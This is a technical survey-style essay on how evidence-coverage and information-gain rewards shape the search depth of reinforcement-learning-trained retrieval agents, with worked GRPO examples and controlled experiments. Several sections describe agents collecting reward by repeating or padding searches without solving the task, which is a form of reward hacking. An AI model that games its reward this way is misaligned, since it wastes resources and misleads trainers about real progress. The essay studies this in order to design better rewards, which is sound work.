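# Evidence-coverage rewards and search depth in retrieval agents: telling better problem solving from reward-driven searching

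## How search agents are trained, and what an extra search turn could mean

A search agent is a language model that answers questions using a search tool, and it chooses when to search, what to ask and when to stop. It writes some reasoning, sends a query to a retriever (a program that returns passages from a document collection such as Wikipedia), reads the results, and then either searches again or answers. Older systems for retrieval-augmented generation typically retrieve once and then write, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

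Many developers now train these choices by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many questions, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. The simplest rule grades only the final answer, but researchers increasingly add a reward for the evidence the agent finds on the way. Agents trained with such a reward can end up searching and writing more. The longer record may sometimes reflect better reasoning, but it is easy to mistake for better reasoning when the reward has simply encouraged more searching.

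### A question that takes two searches

In an example question from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), the task is to find which band a member of the rock group Mother Love Bone had been in earlier. The question doesn't include his name, only that he died shortly before the album "Apple" came out.

A search agent might first write that it needs the member's name, then send a query about Mother Love Bone and a death before "Apple". The retriever returns a paragraph that identifies the member as the singer, Andrew Wood, who died days before the album's planned release. The agent notes that it now needs Wood's earlier band and searches for that. The second set of results includes a paragraph on the only album by Malfunkshun, whose lead singer was Wood, so the agent answers "Malfunkshun".

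A search turn is one query and its results, so the search depth on this question is two. The full record, from the first line of reasoning to the answer, is called a trajectory. Questions like this one, which need facts from more than one document, are called multi-hop questions.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) prompts the model to reason whenever it receives new information, to search as many times as it wants, and to answer once it needs nothing more. When the model finishes writing a query, the software pauses it, runs the search, adds the top passages to the text and lets the model continue. The loop ends when the model answers or reaches a fixed limit on the number of actions. Within that limit, training rather than the instructions determines the search depth.

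Much of the text in a trajectory therefore comes from the retriever. Jin and colleagues exclude the retrieved passages from the training update, so the model learns only from text it wrote itself. This raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 34.3 to 43.1 percent. Measures of reasoning must also exclude these passages. Thinking length, the number of reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) the agent writes, can stay constant while each search adds several passages to the trajectory.

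For the Mother Love Bone question, crowdworkers marked five sentences, spread over two paragraphs, that determine the answer. The documents or facts that annotators mark as needed form the question's support set, and evidence coverage is the fraction of that set that a trajectory has retrieved. If we count by paragraph, the agent above has half coverage after its first search and full coverage after its second. A third search could still find more information about Malfunkshun, but it could not raise coverage.

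### How a group of attempts becomes an update

Much of the work on search agents uses a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The current model makes several attempts at the same question, say G of them. A scoring rule gives attempt number i a reward rᵢ, and the method compares that reward with the rest of the group:

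Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The result Aᵢ is the group-relative advantage. The update makes the tokens of that attempt more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Other terms keep any one update from changing the model too much.

If one of five attempts at the Mother Love Bone question ends in the right answer, and the reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the rewards have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 2, and each failure gets −0.5.

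In the basic version, every token the agent wrote in an attempt shares the same advantage. If the successful attempt contained a pointless third search after the agent had already read about Malfunkshun, training would strengthen that search as much as the two that mattered. Likewise, if one of the failures found Andrew Wood and then went wrong at the last step, training would weaken its good first query as much as its bad ending. Deciding which turns or tokens a reward strengthens or weakens is called credit assignment, and in this version it is very coarse.

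If all five attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from this question. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) stress in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* that this wastes information, because one failed attempt may have retrieved part of the evidence and another none, yet both receive the same answer score.

### Why researchers began to reward retrieval

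An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. The usual scores are exact match, which gives 1 if the answer string matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference is "Malfunkshun", the answer "Malfunkshun of Seattle" scores 0 on exact match and 0.5 on F1. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prefer F1 as a training reward in *SAAS* because it is the smoother signal.

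Three sets of multi-hop questions are often used for both training and testing. HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote based on Wikipedia paragraphs, with the supporting sentences marked. 2WikiMultiHopQA also has annotated supporting documents, and Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) used them in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* to check whether a popular copy of Wikipedia contained the evidence. For MuSiQue, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) combined single-hop questions into 25,000 questions of two to four hops, so that one step relies on the result of another and shortcuts work less well.

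Outcome rewards are easy to compute and hard to dispute, and *ARBOR* (2026) describes them as still the dominant design. But they arrive late and carry little information. *Process vs. Outcome Reward* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists three drawbacks: the agent learns nothing until it has finished all its steps, a late mistake penalizes correct earlier steps, and sparse feedback makes training slow and data-intensive.

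The trouble gets worse with small models and small computing budgets. In *Can David Beat Goliath?*, Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained agents with only a handful of attempts per question. Most attempts retrieved none of the needed evidence, so the groups of attempts contained no successful searches to strengthen, and training strengthened answering from memory instead. The agents almost entirely stopped searching, which Han and colleagues call retrieval collapse.

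The natural remedy is a process reward, which scores intermediate steps. This suits search better than most kinds of reasoning, because a program can check whether a query retrieved a document from the support set, whereas judging free-form argument takes a person or another model. In the all-fail group above, a coverage reward would score the attempt that found Andrew Wood higher than the attempts that found nothing, so the advantages would no longer be zero. The designer can add this reward to the total score, where it affects the training of every token in the trajectory, or assign it to the query that found the evidence.

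Work on process rewards focused less on how much the trained agents searched. *AutoSearch* (2026) criticises it for overlooking excessive searching and the resources this uses. Some designs guard against agents that earn retrieval rewards without solving the task. *Search-R2* (2026), for example, gives its process reward only when the final answer is correct.

Outcome rewards can also increase searching. When Tang and colleagues trained an agent on answer correctness alone, almost no attempts skipped search entirely by training step 50. The share of redundant searches, meaning those made after the agent already had sufficient evidence, rose towards half of all searches. An increase in search depth under a coverage reward may therefore be unrelated to coverage, and testing this requires a comparison with an agent trained from the same starting model on outcome rewards alone.

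### Four explanations of a rise in search depth

Suppose an agent averaged 1.5 search turns per question before a change in its reward and 3 afterwards. The least favorable explanation is that the reward encourages turns that add nothing. Coverage counts all the evidence retrieved so far, so another search cannot lower it, and a trajectory with unnecessary searches can still receive the full reward.

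Zhao and colleagues found something close to this with IGPO, a method that rewards each search for raising the model's probability of the correct answer, which is related to a coverage reward but not the same. Across five benchmarks, their IGPO agent averaged 2.99 turns and 49.1 percent exact match, compared with 1.72 turns and 49.5 percent for an outcome-only agent. On a separate sample of 2,000 questions, the IGPO agent's searches overlapped with its own earlier results at a rate of 40 percent, compared with 4 percent for the outcome-only agent, though I would not call all of that waste.

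On the same sample, its accuracy was also two percentage points higher. When an untrained model was asked to write the next query from the same search histories, it repeated documents at a rate of 36 percent, so a large part of the overlap probably comes with a long search history.

More searching can also repair a fault. When an agent is in retrieval collapse, its first extra searches are likely to be useful. Han and colleagues trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters with a coverage reward and got 3.13 searches per question and 22.6 percent exact match. Rival methods on the same budget made about one search per question or none, and the best of them scored 11.9 percent. The difference can't be credited to the coverage reward alone, because the training also used four expert demonstrations and a procedure for resuming promising unfinished attempts. One rival method also rewarded finding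 the document with the answer, but still averaged only 0.45 searches.

A third possibility is better evidence acquisition, in which the agent writes better queries or follows up leads it used to drop, and so gets more of the needed evidence into its context. Search depth may then hardly change. Huang and colleagues compared an outcome-only agent with one that received coverage credit on its queries. Mean coverage rose from 27.5 to 32.0 percent, while searches per question went from 2.45 to 2.55. At equal coverage, the second agent did not consistently answer better, which suggests that better acquisition was the main change, although the questions at each coverage level differed between the two agents.

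By better reasoning, people usually mean better evidence use, where the agent more often draws the right answer from evidence already in its context. Jin and colleagues lean toward this explanation when they attribute rising rewards, alongside rising search counts, to a model that makes better use of search results. Comparing accuracy at equal evidence coverage tests this explanation, but answers recalled from memory can distort the results. Zhao and colleagues identified 3,321 training questions whose marked evidence was missing from the document collection, and their outcome-only agent still answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once. Those correct answers may be recall or lucky guesses.

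The four explanations lead to different expectations as depth rises:

| Explanation | Accuracy | Coverage | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward pays for turns that add nothing | Flat, or lower if the extra text distracts | Flat | Up |
| The agent recovers from searching too little | Up, mainly where it used to skip needed searches | Up from a low start | Low until depth passes what the question needs |
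| The agent acquires evidence better | Up along with coverage | Up, even at equal depth | Flat or down |
| The agent reasons better over evidence | Up at equal coverage | Need not change | Either way: it may stop sooner, or search again to check |

The last column depends on the measure of redundancy. Tang and colleagues count any search after the agent has sufficient evidence as redundant, whatever it returns, while Zhao and colleagues measure repeated documents. A third query about Malfunkshun that returned only new paragraphs would count as redundant on the first measure but not the second. A search to double-check a fact can look wasteful on both and still prevent a wrong answer.

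Both explanations can be true of the same agent. The training set of Huang and colleagues mixes questions of one, two, three and four hops. If an agent learned to search three times on every question, the extra searches would help on the long questions and be unnecessary on the short ones, and its average accuracy, coverage and redundancy could all rise. An agent can also search both too much and too little. *HiPRAG* (2025) reports cutting over-search, meaning unnecessary or redundant retrieval, to 2.3 percent, but its lowest rate of under-search, the failure to retrieve when the agent needs outside knowledge, was still 29.0 percent. Whether a search is necessary can also change during training. In one run by Tang and colleagues, the share of questions the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7 percent at step 100 to 24.3 percent at step 300, so a search the agent needed early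 on could be unnecessary 200 steps later.

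## Theory: what a reward for evidence coverage pays the agent to do

Whether an agent drops a search it no longer needs depends on how that search affects its reward. Researchers have used several formulas to reward finding the needed evidence, and these differ most in how they treat a search that finds nothing new. Such a search can leave the reward unchanged, lower it or even raise it.

The same formula for scoring coverage can make searches longer or shorter, depending on the rule for assigning credit.

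### Recall makes extra searches free

The most direct formula is recall, which is simply evidence coverage. Han and colleagues give it the same weight as the answer:

total reward = 0.5 × answer score + 0.5 × coverage

With a support set of three documents, each document adds 0.5/3, or about 0.167, to the reward the first time the agent retrieves it. Han and colleagues point out that recall does not penalize a failed search while evidence is still missing. It also does not penalize searches made after all the evidence has been found, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer a short trajectory to a long one.

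Suppose an agent has the right answer and two of the three documents, and its next search has a 10 percent chance of finding the third. Finding it would add 0.167 to the reward, so the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.167, or 0.0167. But the new passages could lead the agent to abandon its correct answer, which would lower the reward by 0.5. If this happens with probability q, the expected loss is 0.5q, so the search raises the expected reward as long as q is below about 3.3 percent. Under an outcome reward alone, the same search cannot raise the reward, so any risk of losing the correct answer is a reason to stop.

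If the agent's answer is wrong, another search can only raise the expected reward, so the sensible policy is to keep searching up to the limit of five searches in this training setup.

### The agent cannot see when coverage is complete

The scoring program has access to the support set, but the agent has only the question and the passages it has retrieved. Two documents may look sufficient to the agent when the annotators marked three, or insufficient when they marked only two.

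The 10 percent in the example could come from this uncertainty. Suppose there is a third document to find in one case out of five, and another search finds it half the time. Over 100 such cases, an agent that always searches again will find the missing document in 10 and miss it in 10. In the other 80, its coverage was already complete. An auditor who counts every search after sufficient evidence as redundant would count 80, yet always searching earns more reward than always stopping, as long as it spoils few answers.

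Some redundant searching is therefore a hedge against incomplete evidence. An agent that learned to recognise the 20 incomplete cases could cut the 80 wasted searches without losing any coverage. This is one way an agent could get better at its task while searching less.

Imperfect annotation adds to the incentive. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Clearing the FoG*, note that other sets of evidence may support a question's answer just as well. An agent that used one of those sets still gets more reward by searching for the documents the annotators marked. The matching rule can also be narrow. Huang and colleagues split Wikipedia into 100-word chunks. A retrieved chunk counts only if it comes from the marked paragraph and contains the start of a marked mention of the answer to that step, so the agent gets no reward for finding the same fact on a different page.

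The reward for the next search also depends on how the formula counts partial progress. Huang and colleagues give the example of a question about the dynasty of the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174. One search found evidence about the monarch and about the father's dynasty but missed the link that identifies the father, so plain coverage is two thirds. They also tested a stricter version that counts a piece of evidence only once the agent has the evidence for the steps before it, which gives one third. A search that now finds the missing link raises both scores to one, a gain of one third under plain coverage and two thirds under the strict version.

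### Formulas that charge for searching

Recall ignores everything the agent retrieved that it did not need. Precision, the share of retrieved documents that belong to the support set, does not, and F1 combines the two. If the agent has retrieved r documents, including h of the n it needs, then

F1 = 2h / (r + n)

An agent that has retrieved six documents, including two of the three it needs, has an F1 of 0.44. If its next search brings three new documents and one is the missing one, F1 rises to 0.50. If none is, F1 falls to 0.33. The possible loss is twice the possible gain, so, ignoring any effect on the answer, the search raises the expected reward only if its chance of success is above two thirds. With recall as the reward, any chance above zero is enough. When Han and colleagues replaced recall with an F1 version, searches on HotpotQA fell from 3.05 to 1.23 per question.

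Paul, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *PROGRESS*, apply F1 to the queries instead of the documents. Before training, a larger model lists the essential queries for each question. A judge model then decides which of the agent's queries match this list in both meaning and granularity, so a query that combines two steps matches neither. If the agent wrote M queries, the list has K, and I match, the score is 2I / (M + K). This score has a weight of 0.2 in the total reward, which also includes exact match and a reward for correct formatting.

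One more query with probability p of a new match raises the expected score when

(I + p) / (M + K + 1) > I / (M + K), which simplifies to p > I / (M + K)

Another query raises the agent's expected F1 only if its chance of matching is greater than half the current F1. An agent with no matches therefore gains from any query that might match. An agent with two matches from two queries, against a list of three items, has an F1 of 0.8, so its next query needs more than a 40 percent chance of matching. If that query matches, the F1 is 1, and a fourth query would lower it to 0.86. The formula therefore encourages the agent to make about as many searches as there are items on the list, whether it would otherwise make fewer or more.

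The reward only weakly discourages extra queries. After the 0.2 weighting, that fourth query lowers the reward by about 0.029, while a correct answer adds 1, so the query still raises the expected reward if it has more than a 3 percent chance of turning a wrong answer into a right one. The score also depends only on what the agent asked, so a well-worded query counts as a match even if the retriever returns nothing useful.

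Wang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Erase to Improve*, charge for repetition. Their reward for each search is

search reward = coverage gain − share of returned documents the agent has already seen

The reward measures coverage by text similarity, so a document that resembles a needed one earns partial credit, and only an improvement on the best match so far counts. Suppose the agent needs three documents, and a search raises the best match for one of them from 0.2 to 1. The gain is 0.8/3, or 0.27. If one of the three documents returned had appeared in an earlier search, the penalty is 0.33, so the search scores −0.07 even though it found missing evidence. A search that returned three new but irrelevant documents would score about zero.

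This formula penalizes a search more for repeating earlier results than for returning useless ones. That matters on multi-hop questions, where follow-up queries about the same people and places often return the same pages. The method also erases searches that score below a threshold and lets the agent try again from that point, so the finished trajectory can contain fewer searches than the agent ran.

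### Formulas that can pay for unneeded searches

Sun and colleagues train agents that query a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. Their support set consists of triples, and they credit each one to the turn that first retrieved it:

turn reward = needed triples retrieved for the first time in this turn / all needed triples

Under first-match credit, the rewards add up to the final coverage, and a repeated retrieval earns nothing. A comparison experiment instead rewarded every retrieval of a needed triple. Under that rule, an agent that repeats one query six times, each time retrieving the same one of three needed triples, receives 6 × 1/3 = 2. That equals the combined reward for full coverage and a perfect outcome score, although the agent's coverage is only one third. After training, 29.4 percent of queries retrieved a known triple again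 under this rule, compared with 8.6 percent under first-match credit.

Other methods do without a support set. IGPO, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, works with the log-probability of the true answer:

turn reward = log p(answer after the turn) − log p(answer before the turn)

A turn that raises the probability of the true answer from 0.5 to 0.6 earns 0.18, and one that raises it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.05. A coverage reward stops when the support set is complete, but this reward continues for as long as further reading makes the model more confident in the true answer, even if the passages only repeat what it has read. Unlike recall, it can also turn negative when a search misleads the model.

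An agent can collect much of this reward without producing a usable answer. *CIGPO* (2026), which trains with a similar information-gain reward, reports the summed gain for 3,972 trajectories. The average was 4.06 for trajectories with correct answers, 2.10 for those with well-formatted wrong answers, and 2.97 for those that broke the required format. The last group's average was nearly three quarters of the figure for correct answers, and its trajectories were the longest, at 2.0 turns compared with 1.5. *CIGPO* acknowledges that the differences may partly reflect how easy the questions were.

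The simplest incentive rewards searching itself. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to write long research reports, and a tenth of the reward is min(N/6, 1), where N is the number of valid tool calls. Each of the first six calls adds 0.0167 regardless of what it returns, and further calls add nothing. A separate formatting term adds another 0.02 for making at least one call.

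The expected gain in the stopping example is also 0.0167, so a recall reward with a 10 percent chance of success gives the agent the same incentive as a flat reward for searching. If an agent's search depth rose towards six under the flat reward, we could explain the increase without assuming that its reasoning had improved.

The table compares what happens to each reward after one more search, leaving aside any effect on the final answer.

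| Reward | Described by | Search finds new needed evidence | Search returns only new, unneeded results | Search returns only results seen before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Han and colleagues | Gain | No change | No change |
| F1 over documents | Han and colleagues | Usually a gain | Loss | No change |
| F1 over queries | Paul and colleagues | Depends on the query's wording | Depends on the query's wording | Depends on the query's wording |
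| First match | Sun and colleagues | Gain | No change | No change |
| Every match | Sun and colleagues | Gain | No change | Gain, if they include needed evidence |
| Coverage gain minus repetition | Wang and colleagues | Gain, less any overlap | No change or a small gain | Loss |
| Information gain | Zhao and colleagues | Usually a gain | Gain or loss | Gain or loss |
| Bonus per search | Zhu and colleagues | Gain, up to six calls | Gain, up to six calls | Gain, up to six calls |

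### How a small bonus becomes a large update

Group-relative training does not use these rewards at face value, because comparing the attempts can magnify a small difference in coverage.

Take four attempts at a question with three needed documents. All four end in a wrong answer:

- Attempt A searches once and finds nothing.
- Attempts B and C search twice each, and each finds one document with its first search.
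- Attempt D searches five times and finds a document with its first, second and fourth searches.

The four rollouts cover 0, 1/3, 1/3 and all of the evidence. An outcome reward alone would give all four an advantage of zero. Adding recall at a weight of 0.5 makes the rewards 0, 0.167, 0.167 and 0.5, and the advantages −1.15, −0.23, −0.23 and +1.61.

With a weight of 0.05 the advantages would be exactly the same, because the differences between the rewards would shrink by a factor of ten and so would the standard deviation that divides them. Huang and colleagues derive this for their own version, where the weight affects the advantages only through a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A small weight therefore keeps coverage subordinate to the answer only in groups where the answer scores differ.

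If the whole trajectory shares one advantage, training makes the two failed searches in attempt D more likely, along with its useful searches and all of its reasoning. It also makes everything in attempt A less likely, including the decision to answer after a single search. More searches can raise coverage but never lower it, so attempts with more searches tend to have higher coverage, and over many questions the updates favour long trajectories. Thinking length can then rise with search depth because the agent writes some reasoning before each query, even though the reward does not measure reasoning.

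How the training objective averages can strengthen this effect. Zhao and colleagues give every token in the group equal weight, so a long attempt influences the update more than a short one. Han and colleagues average over attempts instead.

Huang and colleagues checked 768 groups of five attempts saved from short training runs. The answer scores tied in 332 groups. In 63 of those, or 8 percent of all groups, the attempts had different scores on the strict version of coverage. This share could be higher for a model that fails most questions.

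In 28 of the 63 groups, all attempts earned the same score above zero. If every attempt is fully correct, a coverage bonus can only teach the agent to search more on a question it can already answer.

When the answers differ, the weight matters again. With equal weights, a right answer from memory with no coverage scores 0.5, the same as a wrong answer with full coverage, so training strengthens or weakens both attempts equally. Huang and colleagues add the bonus to the answer score with a weight of 0.25, so a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. In their saved attempts, this bonus reversed the order of only 0.57 percent of the pairs with different answer scores. Paul and colleagues train with PPO, which does not compare attempts in this way, so the cancellation does not apply to their reward.

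### Credit for single searches can remove the push

The alternative is to credit the search that found the evidence. Sun and colleagues give each turn its own return, made up of the outcome score of the whole attempt, a fixed reward for a valid action and the first-match credit for that turn. They then compare that return with the returns of all other turns from all attempts at the question.

Of the ten searches in the four attempts above, five found a document and five did not. If all ten were valid actions and we leave out the final answering turns, each successful search gets an advantage of +1 and each unsuccessful one gets −1. The two unsuccessful searches in attempt D therefore become less likely, whereas a shared advantage would have made them more likely.

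This works cleanly because all the answers were wrong. When outcomes differ, a wasted search can still get credit for its attempt's success. With Sun and colleagues' weights, a valid turn that finds nothing in a perfect attempt has a return of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A turn that finds one of three needed triples in an attempt with an outcome score of zero has a return of 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, so it ranks below the useless turn. Even so, the number of turns fell during their training while the rewards rose, so a coverage reward does not always lengthen search.

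Huang and colleagues use a narrower comparison, in which the first searches of all attempts are compared with each other, then the second searches, and so on. In the example, the first search of attempt A found nothing and gets −1.5, while the other three get +0.5 each. Among the second searches, the one in attempt D found a document and gets +1.15, while the two that found nothing get −0.58 each. Only attempt D made a third, fourth and fifth search, so there is nothing to compare these with, and they get no retrieval credit.

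The credits for the five searches in attempt D show how much the rules differ. The last column gives the values before Huang and colleagues scale them and add them to the outcome advantage.

| Search in attempt D | Found a needed document | One advantage for the whole attempt | Compared with all turns | Compared at the same search step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | +1.61 | +1 | +0.50 |
| 2 | Yes | +1.61 | +1 | +1.15 |
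| 3 | No | +1.61 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | +1.61 | +1 | 0 |
| 5 | No | +1.61 | −1 | 0 |

Comparing attempts at the same step favours a better second query over a worse one, but it doesn't directly reward a third search when the other attempts stopped at two. This fits the very small rise in search depth in Huang and colleagues' comparison. They also apply the credit only to the words of the query. The reasoning around the query keeps the ordinary outcome advantage, so the method doesn't directly affect thinking length either.

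The rule cannot discourage a habit that all attempts share. If every attempt makes a fourth search and none of them finds anything, the credits are all zero, so training has no retrieval signal against that search.

### Discounting favours short trajectories

A discount factor γ below 1 shrinks a reward for every turn the agent waits for it. In the stopping example, an agent that answers now receives 0.5 for the answer and 0.333 for its two documents, or 0.833 in total. If it searches once more, its expected total is 0.85 one turn later, which is worth 0.85γ now. The two options are equal when γ is about 0.98, so a discount of more than 2 percent per turn would make stopping the better choice, even if the extra search carried no risk to the answer.

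The more reward an agent has already secured, the more it loses by continuing to search. An agent with no evidence and a wrong answer loses nothing, while one with complete evidence loses some reward with every further turn. Han and colleagues set the discount factor to 1, which removes this loss.

### When a bonus changes the goal

Reinforcement learning has an older theory of how to give hints along the way without changing what counts as the best behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the central result in 1999. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates it, a bonus preserves the optimal policies if it equals a difference in potential. A potential Φ is any score for how promising a state is, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ as

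F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential Φ is the coverage so far and γ is 1, each newly found document out of three earns 1/3, just as in first-match credit. For tasks that end, the theorem also requires the potential to be zero in the final state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this condition is needed because each step subtracts the potential added by the previous step, but no transition follows the last step to subtract what it added.

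An agent that had collected 2/3 for two documents would therefore lose 2/3 when it answered, so its bonuses would sum to zero, as they would for every other trajectory. The rewards of Han, Sun and Huang and their colleagues include no such deduction. Their coverage gains sum to the final coverage, which depends on how the agent searched, so the best trajectory is now one that answers correctly and also collects the annotated evidence.

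The same applies to information gain, which sums to the total rise in the answer's log-probability. The theory allows this potential to change as the model learns, but it too would have to return to zero at the end of the episode. Even the number of searches so far could serve as a potential, since the agent's state includes its whole history. A bonus per search would then leave the best policy unchanged, provided the accumulated bonus was fully subtracted at the end.

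However, repayment would leave attempts A to D tied again. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) shows that, in tasks that reward only reaching a goal, all trajectories that miss the goal earn the same return if the potential is zero at the end. A method that compares whole trajectories would then learn nothing from these attempts, which is the problem coverage rewards were meant to solve. The paper's method is designed to learn faster by giving up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same, and coverage rewards without repayment make the same tradeoff.

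The change of goal matters more for some questions than for others. Sun and colleagues observe that if no trajectory can earn the full outcome reward without retrieving all the evidence, the outcome reward and the combined reward have the same best trajectories. The best trajectories differ when the agent can answer from memory, from part of the support set or from a source the annotators did not mark. In those cases, even an agent trained perfectly on the combined reward would keep searching for evidence it did not need to answer the question.

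Sun and colleagues want this behaviour so that users can check the evidence behind each answer. If the change of goal explains a rise in search depth, the extra searches should occur mostly on questions that the agent could already answer with less evidence, rather than on those where it used to search too little.

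## Controlled experiments: the same model trained with different rewards

To test whether a reward lengthens search, researchers can train copies of one model with different rewards and count how often each copy searches. This works only if the training is otherwise identical. If one copy also gets expert demonstrations or has its answers scored differently, either could explain a difference in search depth.

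In an early test, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) added a reward for retrieving the right documents to the usual rewards for a correct answer and correct formatting, so that the agent could learn something even when its final answer was wrong. Changing the weight of this retrieval reward had limited impact on training. The paper suggests this is because the outcome reward already favours good queries, since a search that finds the right document often leads to a correct answer.

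That explanation requires some attempts to succeed, so a retrieval reward could matter much more where nearly all of them fail.

### An information-gain reward that doubled search depth in one setting

Zhao and colleagues implemented four training methods in one codebase and used each to train agents on the same 9,000 multi-hop questions, with eight attempts per question and a limit of four turns. They tested the agents on 4,125 questions from five benchmarks.

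The simplest method rewards only an exact match on the final answer. IGPO adds the information-gain reward for each search. GiGPO and Tree-GRPO keep the exact-match reward but divide the credit for the outcome differently. GiGPO finds similar situations in different attempts and compares what the agent did next in each. Tree-GRPO starts new attempts from partway through old ones and compares the continuations. None of the four methods rewards coverage of a support set, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about coverage rewards.

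The increase in search depth mentioned earlier, from 1.72 to 2.99 turns at nearly equal accuracy, comes from this experiment with Qwen3-8B. The same comparison with other models and formats gave different results. The table shows the average number of search turns, with the percentage of exact matches in brackets. Hermes is a tool-call format that the Qwen3 and Qwen2.5-Instruct models had already been trained to use, and "tags" is a simpler format explained in the prompt.

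| Model | Format | Outcome-only | IGPO | GiGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Hermes | 1.72 (49.5) | 2.99 (49.1) | 1.62 (47.2) | 2.07 (44.6) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hermes | 2.09 (45.2) | 2.72 (33.8) | 1.58 (44.6) | 2.01 (41.8) |
| Qwen3-8B | Tags | 2.13 (42.4) | 1.92 (42.9) | 1.61 (45.4) | 2.08 (44.9) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Tags | 2.11 (39.6) | 2.01 (38.1) | 1.67 (41.2) | 1.88 (41.3) |
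| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Tags | 1.99 (45.5) | 1.00 (29.7) | 1.61 (43.5) | 1.74 (40.5) |

IGPO agents searched more than agents trained only on outcome rewards when both used the Hermes format, but less when both used tags. A Hermes call can contain several queries, so turns in the two formats are not quite equivalent.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the IGPO agent averaged one search. It scored highest of the four agents on PopQA, a benchmark of single-hop questions, but got 6.9 percent on MuSiQue, compared with 25.2 percent for the outcome-only agent. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a base model's probability for the true answer is too noisy to train on.

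The doubling was not stable on Qwen3-8B either. In the main experiment, each round of training used 32 questions. With 64, 128, 256 or 512 questions per round, the IGPO agent averaged between 1.47 and 1.56 turns, always fewer than the outcome-only agent. Across all 19 matched pairs of training runs with the four-turn limit, including those in the appendix, IGPO led to more searching than the outcome reward in five pairs and less in 14.

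GiGPO led to less searching in all 19 cases, the most consistent effect on search depth in Zhao and colleagues' data. They attribute it to discounting, which gives more credit to actions closer to the end of an attempt and so favours short attempts.

One proposed explanation for IGPO's excessive searching is that the information-gain reward dominates the update when the answer is wrong. But IGPO also standardizes the gains within each group before using them. Suppose a group contains three searches that raised the log-probability of the true answer by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.3, so the standardized rewards are +1.39, −0.46 and −0.93. The third search made the true answer more likely, yet its own reward is negative. Whether IGPO favours an extra search therefore depends on how that search's gain compares with the others in the group. This may be one reason IGPO doubled search depth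 in one run and reduced it in another.

No run under the four-turn limit averaged more than 3.00 searches, so the limit probably allowed three searches and an answer. If so, the IGPO agent that averaged 2.99 turns used all three searches on nearly every question. It still averaged 3.00 when Zhao and colleagues raised the limit at test time, which suggests that it had learned to search three times regardless of the question.

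Outcome-only agents can reach the same depth. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five passes over the 9,000 questions, the outcome-only agent averaged 2.97 turns and the IGPO agent 3.00. The outcome-only agent was about three times as accurate (46.3 percent versus 14.6 percent), a difference that search depth alone would not have revealed.

### The answer score can change search depth too

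The IGPO and outcome-only runs differ in other ways besides the information-gain reward. The outcome-only agent was rewarded for exact matches, whereas IGPO scores the final answer with F1 and penalizes invalid formatting. Zhao and colleagues also adjusted the learning rate for each method to keep training from collapsing.

The switch from exact match to F1 could matter by itself. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 0.8 billion parameters on MuSiQue separately with three outcome rewards: exact match, F1, and F1 with a minimum reward of 0.1 for a well-formatted wrong answer. They gave no reward for retrieval. They trained the model three times with each outcome reward, changing the random seed that determines the order of the questions and the random choices in the agent's attempts.

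Only one seed ran for a full pass over the data. In that run, the agent trained with the F1 reward went from 6.6 tool calls per question to 3.4. The agent trained with exact match went from 6.5 to 6.2, after a temporary fall in the middle of training. The two agents ended almost three calls per question apart, although neither reward depended on what the agent retrieved.

In this case the F1 agent searched less, but the IGPO agent, which also learned from F1, searched more on Qwen3-8B. The answer score is therefore not an obvious explanation for the doubling. Still, the difference is large enough that comparisons of retrieval rewards should keep the answer score the same.

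### Missing documents let agents earn rewards by guessing

The document collection mattered more than the training method. Many studies of search agents use a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Zhao and colleagues checked this copy against the annotated evidence for HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue and found that it lacked 295,331 supporting documents, which affected 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions.

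The outcome-only agent still answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once. For 831 of them, all eight attempts were correct, so there was nothing to compare. The other 866 had both right and wrong attempts, and training strengthened everything in the right ones, including their searches. Since those searches could not have found all the marked evidence, the difference between right and wrong attempts probably came largely from memory or luck. The other three methods each had between 698 and 890 questions with mixed results.

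Zhao and colleagues then added the missing documents and retrained all four agents. When tested on the complete collection, agents trained on it scored 2 to 6 percentage points higher than agents trained on the incomplete one. The gap shrank to about one point or less when the researchers removed the 3,321 affected questions from training. This suggests that the unanswerable questions caused the gap.

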